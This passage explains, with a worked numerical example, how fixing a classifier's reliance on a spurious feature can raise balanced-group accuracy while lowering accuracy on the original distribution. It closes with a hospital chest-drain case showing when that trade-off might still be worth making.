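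More often, accuracy rises in the rare groups but falls in the common ones. Suppose a spurious input matches the class in 98% of cases, and a classifier gets 99% of those cases right but only 5% of the rest. A repair changes these figures to 90% and 75%. Average accuracy with all four groups weighted equally rises from 52% to 82.5%, but accuracy on new cases from the original source falls from 97.1% to 89.7%.

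The repaired classifier makes fewer errors overall only if the spurious input fails to match the class in more than about 11% of cases in use. If a hospital expects a share well below that, the repair would lower accuracy for most of its patients to protect a few. The hospital might still choose the repair if the errors in the rare group are the dangerous ones, such as missing a collapsed lung in a patient who has no chest drain yet.
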